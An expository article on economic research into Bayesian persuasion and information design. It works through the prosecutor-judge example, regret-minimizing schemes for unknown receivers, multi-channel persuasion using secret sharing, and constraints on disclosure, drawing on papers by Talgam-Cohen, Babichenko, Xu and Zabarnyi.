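# Inbal Talgam-Cohen's Research on Persuasion and Information Design with Babichenko, Xu and Zabarnyi

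## How disclosure can steer a decision

Information design is a branch of economic theory about influencing decisions through disclosure. One party has information, or can arrange to get it, and chooses how much to reveal to a second party, who has to act. Economists also call the subject Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes's rule, the formula a rational person uses to revise probabilities given new evidence. Between 2020 and 2024, the computer scientist Inbal Talgam-Cohen and three co-authors wrote five papers in this field, each changing one assumption of the standard model.

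*Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) opens by distinguishing two ways to influence another person's choice, through incentives or through beliefs. A payment changes what an action is worth to the person who takes it, while disclosure changes only what the person believes it is worth. A car dealer, for example, can lower the price, or she can commission an inspection and show the buyer the report. Economists call the study of the first approach mechanism design, the theory of rules and payments. In *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026) analyze both problems with the same geometry and stress how closely their structures match. The five papers share the question of how far disclosure can substitute for payment.

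### The standard model

The model comes from two Chicago economists, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*. It has a sender, who controls the information, and a receiver, who acts. What the receiver would like to know is the state: whether a defendant is guilty, say, or whether a product is any good. Events run in this order:

1. Sender and receiver share a prior, a probability for each possible state.
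2. The sender commits to a signaling scheme, a rule that fixes, for each state, the probability of sending each signal. She does this before she learns the state, and the receiver sees the rule.
3. Chance settles the state, and the scheme produces a signal.
4. The receiver sees the signal and works out his posterior, the probabilities he now gives to the states.
5. He takes the action that is best for him under that posterior. If two actions tie, he takes the one the sender prefers.

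The sender may not pay the receiver or touch his payoffs in any way, so whatever she gains comes through his beliefs. Nor does she fool him. He knows the scheme, knows why she chose it, and makes no mistakes in updating:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

This rule imposes only one constraint on the sender. The average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of the signal that leads to each, must equal the prior. In symbols, the sum over signals of P(signal) × P(state | signal) equals P(state). A scheme that sometimes makes the receiver more confident of guilt must therefore make him less confident at other times, and these changes, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors that meets this condition Bayes plausible.

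For example, a judge might have a thousand case files, 300 of them about guilty defendants. A signaling scheme sorts the files into piles and tells the judge which pile a file came from. The sender can make any number of piles and mix the files as she likes, but the guilty files must still total 300, so she cannot make every pile look bad for the defendant. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that some scheme can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. The sender's problem is therefore to choose the best way to split the prior.

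### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so he convicts when his posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Her signaling scheme is an investigation, in which she chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. She must report the result in full.

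If the prosecutor discloses nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, and he always acquits. If her investigation always uncovers the truth, he convicts only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. She can get more convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for an innocent one with probability 3/7. Of a thousand defendants, 300 guilty and 300 innocent ones then get a "guilty" result. The judge's posterior after that result is exactly 0.5, and he convicts. The other 400 are all innocent, and he acquits them. He convicts 60% of the time, although he knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

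The averaging constraint prevents any scheme from doing better. The judge convicts only on piles that are at least half guilty. There are 300 guilty files, so these piles can hold at most 600 files in total.

Kamenica and Gentzkow get the same number from a graph, using a method that works for any preferences, at least when there are few enough states to draw. They plot the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's posterior. The payoff is 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and 1 from there on. They then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, is the most the prosecutor can get. She should induce the posteriors at the two ends of the sloped line, which are 0 (certainty of innocence) and 0.5 (an even chance of guilt).

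Both posteriors are as bad for the prosecutor's case as they can be without changing the verdict. When the judge acquits, he is certain of innocence, because the prosecutor would lose a possible conviction if any guilty defendant were acquitted. When he convicts, he is indifferent between the two verdicts, because if he were more confident of guilt, the prosecutor could have had more innocent defendants convicted. The judge therefore gains nothing from the investigation. With no information, he acquits everyone and is right in 700 cases out of a thousand. Under the prosecutor's scheme, he is right about 300 guilty and 400 innocent defendants, which is again 700.

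Disclosure does not always help the sender. If the prior probability of guilt had been 0.6, the judge would have convicted everyone without an investigation, so the prosecutor would have done best not to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in the general model, a sender gains if there is some information she would want to share and a small change in the receiver's beliefs would not alter his default choice. The second condition lets her sometimes send good news that changes his choice, and otherwise send bad news that is too weak to change it.

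The same numbers can be used to compare disclosure with payments. Suppose the judge is replaced by a buyer for whom a product is worth 1 more than its price if it is good and 1 less if it is bad, with a 0.3 chance that it is good. By the arithmetic above, disclosure alone sells the product 60% of the time. Without disclosure, the buyer expects to lose 0.4 on the purchase, so the seller would have to pay him 0.4 per sale. Reaching the same 60% would cost her 0.24 on average, all of which disclosure saves. If she wants to sell every time, however, disclosure saves her nothing. Without it, she pays every buyer 0.4. With it, she pays nothing to six buyers in ten but must pay 1 to each of the other four, who know that the product is bad, so she still pays 0.4 on average. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* combines the two tools by adding payments that change hands only when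 the receiver follows the sender's recommendation.

### What commitment buys

If the prosecutor could look at the result of her investigation and then say whatever she liked, she would say "guilty" every time. The judge would learn nothing and would acquit all thousand defendants. She gets her 600 convictions only because she has commitment, the ability to bind herself to a scheme before she knows the state. This lets the judge rely on what her signals mean.

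Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is a strong assumption, but they list settings where it is close to true. Sometimes the law imposes it. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused violates due process. Schools commit to coarse grading policies, and rating agencies commit to procedures for scoring hospitals. Major journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling anyone. In all these cases, the sender can choose how precise the information will be but must accept the result.

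The prosecutor example fits the model imperfectly, though, because the model also requires her to control what evidence is produced. If an unexpected witness turns up, the *Brady* rule obliges her to report testimony she would rather not have. Even when a sender cannot commit, the model gives an upper bound on her payoff, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as she would in any other communication game with the same payoffs.

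### Why a threshold is enough

In many applications, the receiver has only two options, such as buying or not buying, and the sender prefers the same one whatever the state. The best scheme can then be found by a procedure that Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, describe as packing a knapsack.

The sender needs only two signals, a "high" one after which the receiver acts and a "low" one for everything else. If the receiver would act after either of two signals, he would also act after a single signal that merged them, because his expected gain from acting would be an average of two gains that were not negative. Choosing which states to include in the high signal is then a knapsack problem, in which the states are the items and each item's weight is its prior probability. The sender wants to pack as much weight as she can while keeping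 the receiver's expected gain from acting, averaged over the packed states, from falling below zero.

The greedy method solves this. The sender includes in the high signal the state the receiver likes best, then the next best, and continues until he is only just willing to act, splitting the last state if necessary. The order matters because if a scheme left out some of a better state while including some of a worse one, the sender could swap equal amounts of the two. The high signal would be just as likely and the receiver would be better off when he saw it, so she could include a little more and he would still act.

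Suppose a product has three possible qualities. A good one (probability 0.2) gives the buyer a gain of 3, a middling one (0.5) a loss of 1, and a bad one (0.3) a loss of 4. The good state gives the knapsack a capacity of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the middling state uses 0.5 of it. The remaining 0.1 has room for 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 of probability from the bad state, which is one twelfth of that state's total. So the seller sends the high signal whenever the product is good or middling, and one time in twelve when it is bad. The buyer buys with probability 0.725, compared with 0.2 under full disclosure and 0 under no disclosure.

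This is a threshold scheme, which pools the states the receiver likes best into the high signal and the rest into the low one. The threshold t is a point on the interval from 0 to 1, where the states are arranged from worst to best and each takes up a length equal to its prior probability. The scheme reveals only whether a point drawn uniformly at random from the interval lies above t, so the high signal has probability 1 − t. The seller's best threshold is 0.275 and the prosecutor's is 0.4.

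Setting the threshold slightly too low hurts the prosecutor much more than setting it slightly too high. If she sets it at 0.45, the judge still convicts on the high signal, and she gets convictions in 55% of cases instead of 60%. If she sets it at 0.35, the high signal covers 650 files, 300 of them for guilty defendants. The judge's posterior is then about 0.46, which is too low for him to convict, so she gets no convictions.

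### Five papers and the assumptions they relax

Talgam-Cohen wrote five papers on persuasion and information design with Yakov Babichenko and Konstantin Zabarnyi, and Haifeng Xu joined them for the last four. The first was *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (December 2020, and at the AAAI conference in 2021). The next four were *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (May 2021, and in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2022); *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (November 2021, and at the ITCS conference in 2022); *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (September 2022, and at the EC conference in 2024); and *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (November 2023, revised in September 2024). Talgam-Cohen is at Tel Aviv University and the Technion in Haifa. Babichenko and Zabarnyi worked on all five papers at the Technion, and Xu moved from the University of Virginia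 to the University of Chicago during the series. Babichenko and Talgam-Cohen supervised Zabarnyi's dissertation, which covers the same themes and won the 2024 Doctoral Dissertation Award from SIGecom, the professional society for research on economics and computation.

"Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion" drops the assumption that the sender knows the receiver's preferences. A prosecutor may not know whether a particular judge convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5 or 0.6. If she designs her evidence for a threshold of 0.5 and the judge requires 0.6, she can end up with no convictions at all. The paper studies how small she can keep her regret, which is the worst-case gap between the utility she gets and the utility she could have got had she known the judge's threshold.

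The assumption of unrestricted disclosure also seldom holds in practice. When an advertising platform auctions the chance to show a user an ad, it knows the user's profile but the advertisers do not. Privacy and anti-discrimination rules may limit what the platform can tell them. Limits can also come from the receiver, such as a busy executive whose advisers must keep briefings short. The constraints paper models all such limits as restrictions on the posteriors a scheme may produce.

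Most earlier work with several receivers allowed the sender either to make one public announcement or to send each receiver private messages. But a local politician speaks through several media outlets, and each voter follows some of them, so the multi-channel paper lets each receiver see his own subset of the channels. The cheap talk paper drops the assumption that the sender can commit to a disclosure policy, which a broker advising an investor or a think tank advising a lawmaker usually cannot do.

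In all of these settings, chance determines the state, and disclosure cannot change it. In the principal-agent paper, the hidden fact is how hard an employee works, which the employee chooses. There is no prior over effort, because effort depends on pay, and the pay an employer offers depends on what she will be able to observe. The model also allows payments, which Kamenica and Gentzkow ruled out, and a regulator designs the information by deciding what the employer observes.

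## Persuading someone whose preferences are unknown

A prosecutor who is unsure of the judge's cutoff can safely disclose everything, but then she wins only 30% of her cases. In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko and colleagues look for schemes that limit a sender's losses whatever the receiver's preferences are. The receiver still chooses whether to act, and the sender gets 1 if he does and 0 if he does not, so her expected payoff is the probability that he acts. How far she can limit her losses depends mainly on whether she knows how he ranks the states.

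### A game against an adversary

The sender first picks a signaling scheme π. An adversary then picks the receiver's utility u, meaning what he gains or loses by acting in each state. Let V*(u) be the most that a sender who knew u could get, and V(π, u) what the scheme π yields. Regret is then

Reg(π) = max over u of [V*(u) − V(π, u)]

Reg = min over π of Reg(π)

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If regret is 0, the sender does as well as if it knew the receiver's utility. If regret is close to 1, there is some receiver whom a sender who knew the utility would almost always persuade, but whom a sender who didn't know it would almost never persuade. The game is zero-sum and has a value, so the sender would do no better if the adversary had to first announce its probability of picking each utility.

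A more familiar approach would give the sender a prior over the receiver's possible utilities. Babichenko and colleagues object that she is no more likely to know this prior precisely than to know the utility itself. This approach would also reduce the problem to the standard model, because the sender could calculate the probability that the receiver acts at any posterior, plot it, and draw the concave curve above it as before.

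Maximizing her worst-case payoff does not help her either. The adversary can pick a receiver who never acts, so every scheme has a worst case of 0 and she has no reason to prefer one to another. Regret avoids this problem because even an informed sender would get nothing from such a receiver, so the regret is 0. A third option is the ratio of the ignorant sender's payoff to the informed sender's, which gives more pessimistic results than the difference does.

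### A sender who knows nothing

Even if the prosecutor does not know whether the judge would rather convict the guilty or the innocent, she can keep her regret to 1/2. Her investigation returns "guilty" for all 300 guilty defendants and for 200 of the 700 innocent ones, so the posterior probability of guilt is 0.6 half the time and 0 the other half. If the judge convicts after at least one of the results, she wins at least half her cases. If he convicts after neither, he must require a probability of guilt above 0.6. In that case even a prosecutor who knew his preferences would win less than half, because 500 convictions would require more than 300 guilty defendants.

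No scheme does better. If a scheme leaves the posterior at or below the prior of 0.3 in at most half of cases, the adversary picks a perverse judge who convicts only at 0.3 or below. An informed prosecutor would disclose nothing and win every case against him, while a prosecutor using the scheme would win at most half. Otherwise, the adversary picks a judge who requires a posterior slightly above 0.3. For example, if a scheme raises the posterior above 0.3 in 40% of cases, the adversary can choose a judge who requires one third. An informed prosecutor would win 90% of cases against him, while a prosecutor using the scheme would win at most 40%.

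Regret is also 1/2 with three equally likely states, but it grows as states multiply. For n states and any prior, Babichenko and colleagues prove that

1 − 2/√n ≤ Reg ≤ 1 − 1/(4n²)

The lower bound comes from hiding one good state among bad ones. For example, a product might come in 10,000 equally likely varieties, and the seller knows nothing about the buyer's taste. The buyer loves one variety, detests 100, and mildly dislikes the other 9,899. His gain from the one he loves offsets his combined losses from the ones he mildly dislikes. A seller who knew his taste would announce only whether the variety was one of the detested 100, and the buyer would buy 99% of the time.

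The ignorant seller has to pool varieties blindly, and the buyer buys only if the pool includes the good variety and none of the detested ones. A pool of 100 varieties or fewer has at most a 1% chance of including the good one. A larger pool is more likely to include it but will probably include a detested one too. For a pool of 1,000, the chance of including the good variety and no detested ones is below one in a hundred thousand. Whatever she does, she sells at most 1% of the time, so her regret is at least 0.98.

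The upper bound is barely below 1, and full disclosure alone would not achieve it. A receiver may like one very rare state so much that he would act if told nothing, and full disclosure persuades him only when that state occurs. The scheme behind the bound therefore reveals the state most of the time but occasionally pools a likely state with an unlikely one. The paper leaves open where the true figure lies between the two bounds.

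### A sender who knows the ranking

Often a sender does know which states the receiver prefers. Buyers like better quality, and judges would rather convict the guilty. With this knowledge alone, regret never exceeds 1/e, about 0.37, however many states there are. If μ is the prior probability of the receiver's favorite state, then

Reg = 1/e if μ ≤ 1/e

Reg = −μ ln μ if μ > 1/e

The ranking is so valuable because the sender needs nothing else to construct threshold schemes. For any receiver with that ranking, some threshold x is best for the sender, and the receiver acts on the high signal of a scheme with threshold y whenever y ≥ x. The adversary's choice of a utility function therefore amounts to choosing x. A sender who knows the utility function gets 1 − x, while one who doesn't and uses threshold y gets 1 − y if y ≥ x and nothing if y < x.

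An adversary can exploit any fixed threshold. If the prosecutor always uses 0.5, the adversary can pick a judge who would have convicted everyone without evidence, or one for whom 0.5 is slightly too low. The prosecutor loses half either way, so she draws her threshold at random from a distribution that makes her regret the same for every x.

This requirement determines the distribution. When x rises by a small amount dx, the informed sender's payoff falls by dx, so the ignorant sender's must fall by dx too. What she loses is the payoff from thresholds between x and x + dx, which used to persuade the receiver and no longer do. If f is the density of her draw, that loss is (1 − x) f(x) dx. Setting it equal to dx gives f(x) = 1/(1 − x). The probability of drawing a threshold below y is then −ln(1 − y), which reaches 1 at y = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. For any x up to that point,

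expected payoff = ∫ from x to 1 − 1/e of (1 − y) × 1/(1 − y) dy = 1 − 1/e − x

regret = (1 − x) − (1 − 1/e − x) = 1/e

If x is higher still, she gets nothing, but an informed sender would get less than 1/e, so regret is smaller. She can implement the scheme by drawing a number z uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and using the threshold 1 − e^(−z). The receiver sees which threshold she drew. This scheme has a continuum of signals, while the standard model needs only two.

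The second line of the formula covers favorite states with a prior μ above 1/e. The sender never needs a threshold above 1 − μ, because a receiver who would not act even in his favorite state cannot be persuaded. She therefore draws thresholds only up to 1 − μ and puts the remaining probability, 1 + ln μ, on 1 − μ itself, where she reveals only whether the favorite state has occurred. Regret is 0.35 when μ is 0.5 and 0.09 when μ is 0.9.

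To show that no other scheme beats 1/e, Babichenko and colleagues give the adversary a random strategy of its own. It picks x = 0 with probability 1/e and otherwise draws x from the same range with density 1/(e(1 − x)²). It also makes all states but the favorite equally bad, so the sender gains nothing by distinguishing them. Against this mixture of receivers, every threshold in the range yields 1/e on average, while an informed sender would average 2/e. Babichenko and colleagues then use the concave-curve method to show that other kinds of schemes do no better.

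The theorem also caps the value of market research. A seller who earns 1 per sale and uses the random scheme should never pay more than 0.37 to learn a buyer's preferences exactly.

### The guarantee against particular judges

From the judge's point of view, guilt is the state that most favors conviction. Its prior is 0.3, which is below 1/e, so the prosecutor's regret is 0.37. The best threshold against a judge who convicts at 0.5 is 0.4. Against this judge, she wins 23% of her cases (0.63 − 0.4) instead of 60%. About half of the thresholds she draws are below 0.4 and win nothing. The table compares her results against different judges with those of full disclosure.

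| Judge convicts at | Best if she knew | Random threshold | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 63% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 13% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

For an individual judge, the guarantee can be very weak. Full disclosure does better against anyone who requires more than about 0.45, and the random scheme never persuades a judge who requires more than about 0.82. With a regret of 0.37, the prosecutor could win nothing whenever a prosecutor who knew the judge's threshold would win 37% or less. In exchange, the random scheme limits how far she can fall short of what was possible to 37 percentage points, compared with 70 under full disclosure. The random scheme makes sense if she fears missing an easy conviction more than losing a hard case.

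Real receivers are also less hostile than the adversary. In *Persuasion without Priors*, Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025) study a closely related model with two states. They test its regret-minimizing scheme on a population of receivers spread evenly across types. The scheme falls less than 1/9 short of the best scheme for a sender who knows that population. A scheme designed for a known population can lose everything if the actual population is different.

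They also ask whether uncertainty makes the sender more honest, meaning that she recommends acting in the bad state less often. A little uncertainty does, because she leaves a safety margin, but a lot can make her less honest. The prosecutor who knows the judge's cutoff is 0.5 has 43% of innocent defendants labeled "guilty", compared with an average of 47% under the random scheme.

### Loss as a ratio

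A sender who minds losing hard cases might prefer to guarantee a fixed share of whatever an informed sender would get. If she knows the ranking, the largest share she can guarantee is

1 / (1 + ln(1/μ))

For the prosecutor this is 45%. She again randomizes over thresholds, but with probability 0.45 she reveals whether the defendant is guilty. She then wins 27% of cases against the judge who convicts at 0.5 and 14% against one who demands certainty. However, she wins only 45% against a judge who would otherwise have convicted everyone.

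The share shrinks as the favorite state becomes rarer, to 18% when μ is 0.01 and 13% when it is 0.001. With many states, each is usually unlikely, so no constant share can be guaranteed. Babichenko and colleagues also show that high regret means a low guaranteed share. If regret is R, the share is at most 1/R − 1, which is about 2% for the seller with 10,000 varieties. They take these results as a reason to prefer regret. But regret looks better partly because it gives little weight to receivers who are hard to persuade, since the sender has little to lose on them.

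### Products with several attributes

A seller may know that a buyer wants a car to be both fast and economical, but not how he trades one against the other. If faster cars are always less economical, then of any two cars, one is faster and the other more economical, so he could rank the cars in any order. The seller is no better off than if she knew nothing about his preferences, and her regret can approach 1 even with only two attributes, provided there are enough quality levels.

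If the k attributes are independent, regret is at most 1 − 2^(−k). The seller reveals only whether the product is above the median on every attribute, which happens with probability 2^(−k). If the buyer buys when told that it is, she sells with at least that probability. If he does not, he would never buy a product that was below the median on every attribute. Such products also have probability 2^(−k), so even a seller who knew his preferences could sell with probability at most 1 − 2^(−k). The bound is 0.75 for two attributes and 0.875 for three, so it weakens quickly as attributes are added. Babichenko and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for positively correlated attributes.

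### Unknown beliefs and outside information

A sender may be unsure of more than the receiver's preferences. In Parakhonyak and Sobolev's model, the receiver's prior may differ from the sender's, and she may know neither his prior nor the true probabilities of the states. With two states, regret can then reach about 0.57. It falls back to at most 1/e if she learns the true probabilities, or if she knows both what the receiver gets by not acting and that his prior is correct, even if she does not know the probabilities herself.

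With many states, an unknown prior is much more damaging, and regret tends to 1 even though the sender knows how the receiver ranks the states. The adversary gives the receiver a prior that makes a few randomly chosen states seem far more likely than the rest. Pooling any of them into the high signal stops it from persuading him, as the detested varieties did, and an informed sender would leave out just those states. If the informed and uninformed senders may both use only threshold schemes, like a pass-fail certificate, the 1/e bound holds again. Knowing the ranking therefore protects the sender only where a threshold scheme is the right benchmark, as it always is with a shared prior.

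Dworczak and Pavan, in *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (2022), assume that the sender knows the receiver's preferences but not what else he may learn. The adversary sees her signal and adds another. Suppose the prosecutor uses her original scheme against the judge who convicts at 0.5. The adversary can prove guilt in 2% of the cases with a "guilty" result, which lowers the judge's belief in guilt to 0.49 in the rest. He then convicts 12 defendants in a thousand instead of 600. If she discloses everything, he convicts 300, because the adversary has nothing to add. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) gives this as the general reason why full disclosure has the best worst case.

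*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) explains that when several schemes have an equally good worst case, Dworczak and Pavan choose the one that does best if the receiver learns nothing more. In the prosecutor's case, only full disclosure qualifies. She therefore reveals everything when she fears outside information, but randomizes when she is unsure of the judge's cutoff.

The plain worst case can also be useful when preferences are unknown, provided the sender knows something about them. Babichenko and colleagues left open what the sender might know. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2021) gives one answer, the average cutoff among possible receivers. If the average is 0.5 and the prior 0.3, the prosecutor should reveal innocence outright 40% of the time and otherwise spread the posterior evenly between 0 and 1. A judge with cutoff r then convicts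 with probability 0.6 × (1 − r). This probability is linear in r, so only the average cutoff matters, and the prosecutor is guaranteed a 30% chance of conviction.

### Learning from repeated encounters

A sender who meets many receivers can learn from experience. Castiglioni and colleagues introduced this approach in *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2020). In each round an adversary picks the receiver's type from a finite set, and the sender tries to do nearly as well as the best single scheme in hindsight.

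That is a weaker benchmark than in the one-shot model, which compares her with a sender who tailors the scheme to each receiver. Suppose half the judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and half when it is at least 0.6. The best single scheme aims at 0.6 and wins 50% of cases, while tailored schemes would average 55%. With the weaker benchmark, her average regret per round can shrink toward zero, which is impossible in the one-shot model. However, she must still know the prior and the list of possible types. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) points this out and drops both assumptions.

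Computation is another obstacle, because the early algorithms could need exponential time in each round. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) gives the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a receiver with two options and a fixed outside source of information that the sender cannot see. The sender experiments for a while and then settles on a scheme. Her total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round can take 16 times as many rounds.

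### More than two options

The 1/e theorem covers a receiver who can only act or not act. In the journal version, Babichenko and colleagues note that, with two states, the same bound holds for any number of actions, as long as the sender's payoff never falls when the receiver becomes more confident of the better state.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) allows any finite number of states and actions but assumes that the sender knows the receiver's utilities to within a small error. Usually a small error lowers her payoff only slightly, since she can leave a safety margin. A prosecutor unsure whether the cutoff is 0.50 or 0.51 aims at 0.51 and wins 59% of cases.

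Sometimes no margin is possible. In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and she values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. The recruiter rejects unqualified candidates and is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified one. If he slightly prefers the long-term contract, she gets 0.5 on average by fully disclosing whether she is qualified. If he slightly prefers the short-term one, he won't offer her the long-term contract even when he is certain she is qualified, so no evidence can get it for her and her payoff is below 0.1.

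Gradwohl and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional. For almost all payoffs, a sender who minimizes regret or maximizes her worst-case payoff loses very little when her error is small. They do not derive the sender's schemes, and the explicit solutions they cite are for receivers with two actions.

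## When the sender's channels, messages or commitment are limited

In the models so far, one receiver sees whatever the sender chooses to show him. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, each receiver sees only some of the sender's channels. Babichenko and colleagues determine when one arrangement of channels is better for the sender than another. Two companion papers restrict what the sender's signals may reveal and take away her ability to commit.

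### Who sees which channel

Persuasion ranges from public, where all receivers see the same single channel, to private, where each receiver has their own channel.

The sender's difficulty comes from information-dominating pairs of receivers, in which the first sees every channel the second sees, so she cannot tell the second anything without also telling the first. Suppose a project is equally likely to benefit the city or the countryside, and a politician needs the votes of a city councillor and a rural one. The city councillor votes yes if the chance that it benefits the city is at least one half. The rural councillor votes yes only if he is certain that it benefits the countryside. If the rural councillor follows an outlet that the city councillor does not, the politician can tell the truth there and reveal nothing elsewhere. She then wins both votes whenever the project benefits the countryside,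 which is half the time. If the city councillor follows all the same outlets, she never wins both, because any news that convinces the rural councillor to vote yes makes the city councillor vote no.

Babichenko and colleagues prove that channel structure A is at least as good for the sender as structure B in every persuasion problem exactly when every information-dominating pair in A is also an information-dominating pair in B. This covers all priors and all preferences, including those of receivers who care what the others do. If each structure has a pair that the other lacks, each is better for the sender in some problems.

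Private persuasion has no such pairs, so no structure is better for the sender. Any other structure without such pairs is just as good, however many receivers share each channel.

Galperti and Perego had already proved a very similar theorem in *Belief Meddling in Social Networks* (2019), later published as *Games with information constraints* (2025), as Babichenko and colleagues acknowledge. In Galperti and Perego's model, the sender can speak only to certain people, the "seeds", who pass on everything they hear, so each seed works like a channel.

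### Hiding messages in shared channels

The proof uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. Suppose there are four channels, A, B, C and D, and six receivers, each of whom sees a different pair of them, so no receiver sees everything that another sees.

The sender wants to give the digit 5 to the receiver who sees channels A and B, and to nobody else. She draws a random digit as a key, say 7, and adds it to 5 to get 12. She sends the last digit, 2, on channel A and the key, 7, on channel B. The intended receiver can work out that the sum was 12, and subtracts 7 to recover the 5. Two other receivers see A but not B, and to them the 2 could stand for any digit, because every key was equally likely. Two others see B but not A, and the key is unrelated to the message. The receiver who sees C and D gets neither digit.

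The sender can do the same for all six receivers at once, with a fresh key for each, so that every channel carries three digits. Seeing a random digit does not change a rational receiver's beliefs, so each receiver ends up with the same posterior that a private message would have given him.

With other structures, she may need several keys. For each other receiver who sees the channel carrying the message, she adds a key and sends it on a channel that the intended receiver sees but the other does not. Such a channel exists unless the other receiver information-dominates the intended one, so only these pairs restrict her. The full proof brings in the receivers one at a time and shows that she can keep each from learning anything beyond his own message and those of the receivers he dominates.

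The technique also saves channels. To reach k receivers privately, the sender needs only the smallest number m for which

C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) ≥ k

where C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) is the number of ways to choose half of the m channels, rounded down. She gives each receiver a different set of that size. For 1,000 receivers she needs 13 channels, since 12 channels provide only 924 sets and 13 provide 1,716. A million receivers need 23. Fewer channels never suffice, because by a theorem of the mathematician Emanuel Sperner, any larger collection of sets includes one that contains another.

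As a description of politics or advertising, the result requires a lot of the audience. Voters would have to note down meaningless digits from two newspapers and combine them. They would also have to keep the digits to themselves, because in the example the receivers who see A and C could work out the 5 by sharing digits with those who see B and C.

### Receivers who talk to one another

The theorem applies to people who share messages with their friends. Suppose each person in a network sees the message addressed to him and those addressed to his neighbors. If at least four people form a circle, there are no information-dominating pairs, because each neighbor also sees the message addressed to the person on his other side. The sender therefore does as well as if nobody shared messages.

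In *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025) use this result to show that more conversation can help the sender. In their example, a company wants at least five of nine clients to adopt a product that is good with probability 1/3. A client adopts if his posterior probability that the product is good is at least 1/2.

| Network | Links | Chance that at least five adopt |
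|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 14/15 |
| Four pairs and one client alone | 4 | 8/9 |
| Circle | 9 | 14/15 |
| Everyone linked | 36 | 2/3 |

If the product is good, the company recommends it to everyone. Each client will then follow a recommendation as long as the probability that the product is bad and recommended to them is at most 1/3. Over nine clients, these probabilities can add up to 3. Without communication, the company reaches this total by sometimes recommending a bad product to five clients chosen at random, so the probability that the product is bad and succeeds is 3/5. Adding the 1/3 probability that the product is good gives a total success probability of 14/15.

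Clients in a pair see the same messages and act alike, so a group of exactly five must include the client who is alone. His allowance of 1/3 means the company can use such groups with probability at most 1/3. They use up 5/3 of the total allowance, and the remaining 4/3 allows groups of six with probability 2/9. The company's total is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/9 = 8/9. Linking the clients in a circle removes the dominating pairs and brings the company back to 14/15. The clients are worse off because they adopt a bad product more often. Kerman and colleagues find the same effect in larger families of networks, including corporate hierarchies and loosely connected social groups.

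Messages in this example travel only one step. If clients passed on everything they heard, as in Galperti and Perego's model, everyone in the circle would see every message, and the chance would fall to 2/3. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies a related risk, that private signals leak.

### Finding the best scheme

Babichenko and colleagues give an efficient method for deciding what to send in "forest" structures, in which the diagram of who dominates whom branches without rejoining, like the organization chart of a compartmentalized intelligence agency. The method assumes a fixed number of states, receivers who do not affect one another, and a sender whose payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each receiver. It restricts posteriors to a fine grid and finds a scheme within any chosen distance ε of the best, in time that grows polynomially with the number of receivers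 and with 1/ε.

The problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and packing problems that researchers have worked on for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The problem is hard because the channels' audiences overlap. Suppose a company gains a lot if the readers of at least ten of fifty newsletters learn that its product is good, but loses a little for every rival who finds out. Each rival subscribes to several newsletters, so the company has to find the ten that together reach the fewest rivals, which is an NP-hard problem. If it had a private channel to each person, it could leave out the rivals, and if it had only one public channel, it would have no newsletters to choose among. Babichenko and colleagues prove that, for payoffs of this kind,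 the best scheme is easy to compute in both of these cases but hard in the cases between them.

### Limits on what signals may reveal

*Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* returns to a single receiver and distinguishes two kinds of limit on his posteriors. In an ad auction, for example, a privacy rule might cap how far any signal moves advertisers' beliefs about a user (an ex post constraint) or only how far signals move them on average (an ex ante constraint). Babichenko and colleagues point out that ex post constraints protect each individual, while ex ante constraints protect groups, for instance by limiting what advertisers learn about their shopping habits. With k states and m constraints, the sender never needs more than k signals under ex post constraints, as in the standard model, but may need k + m under ex ante constraints.

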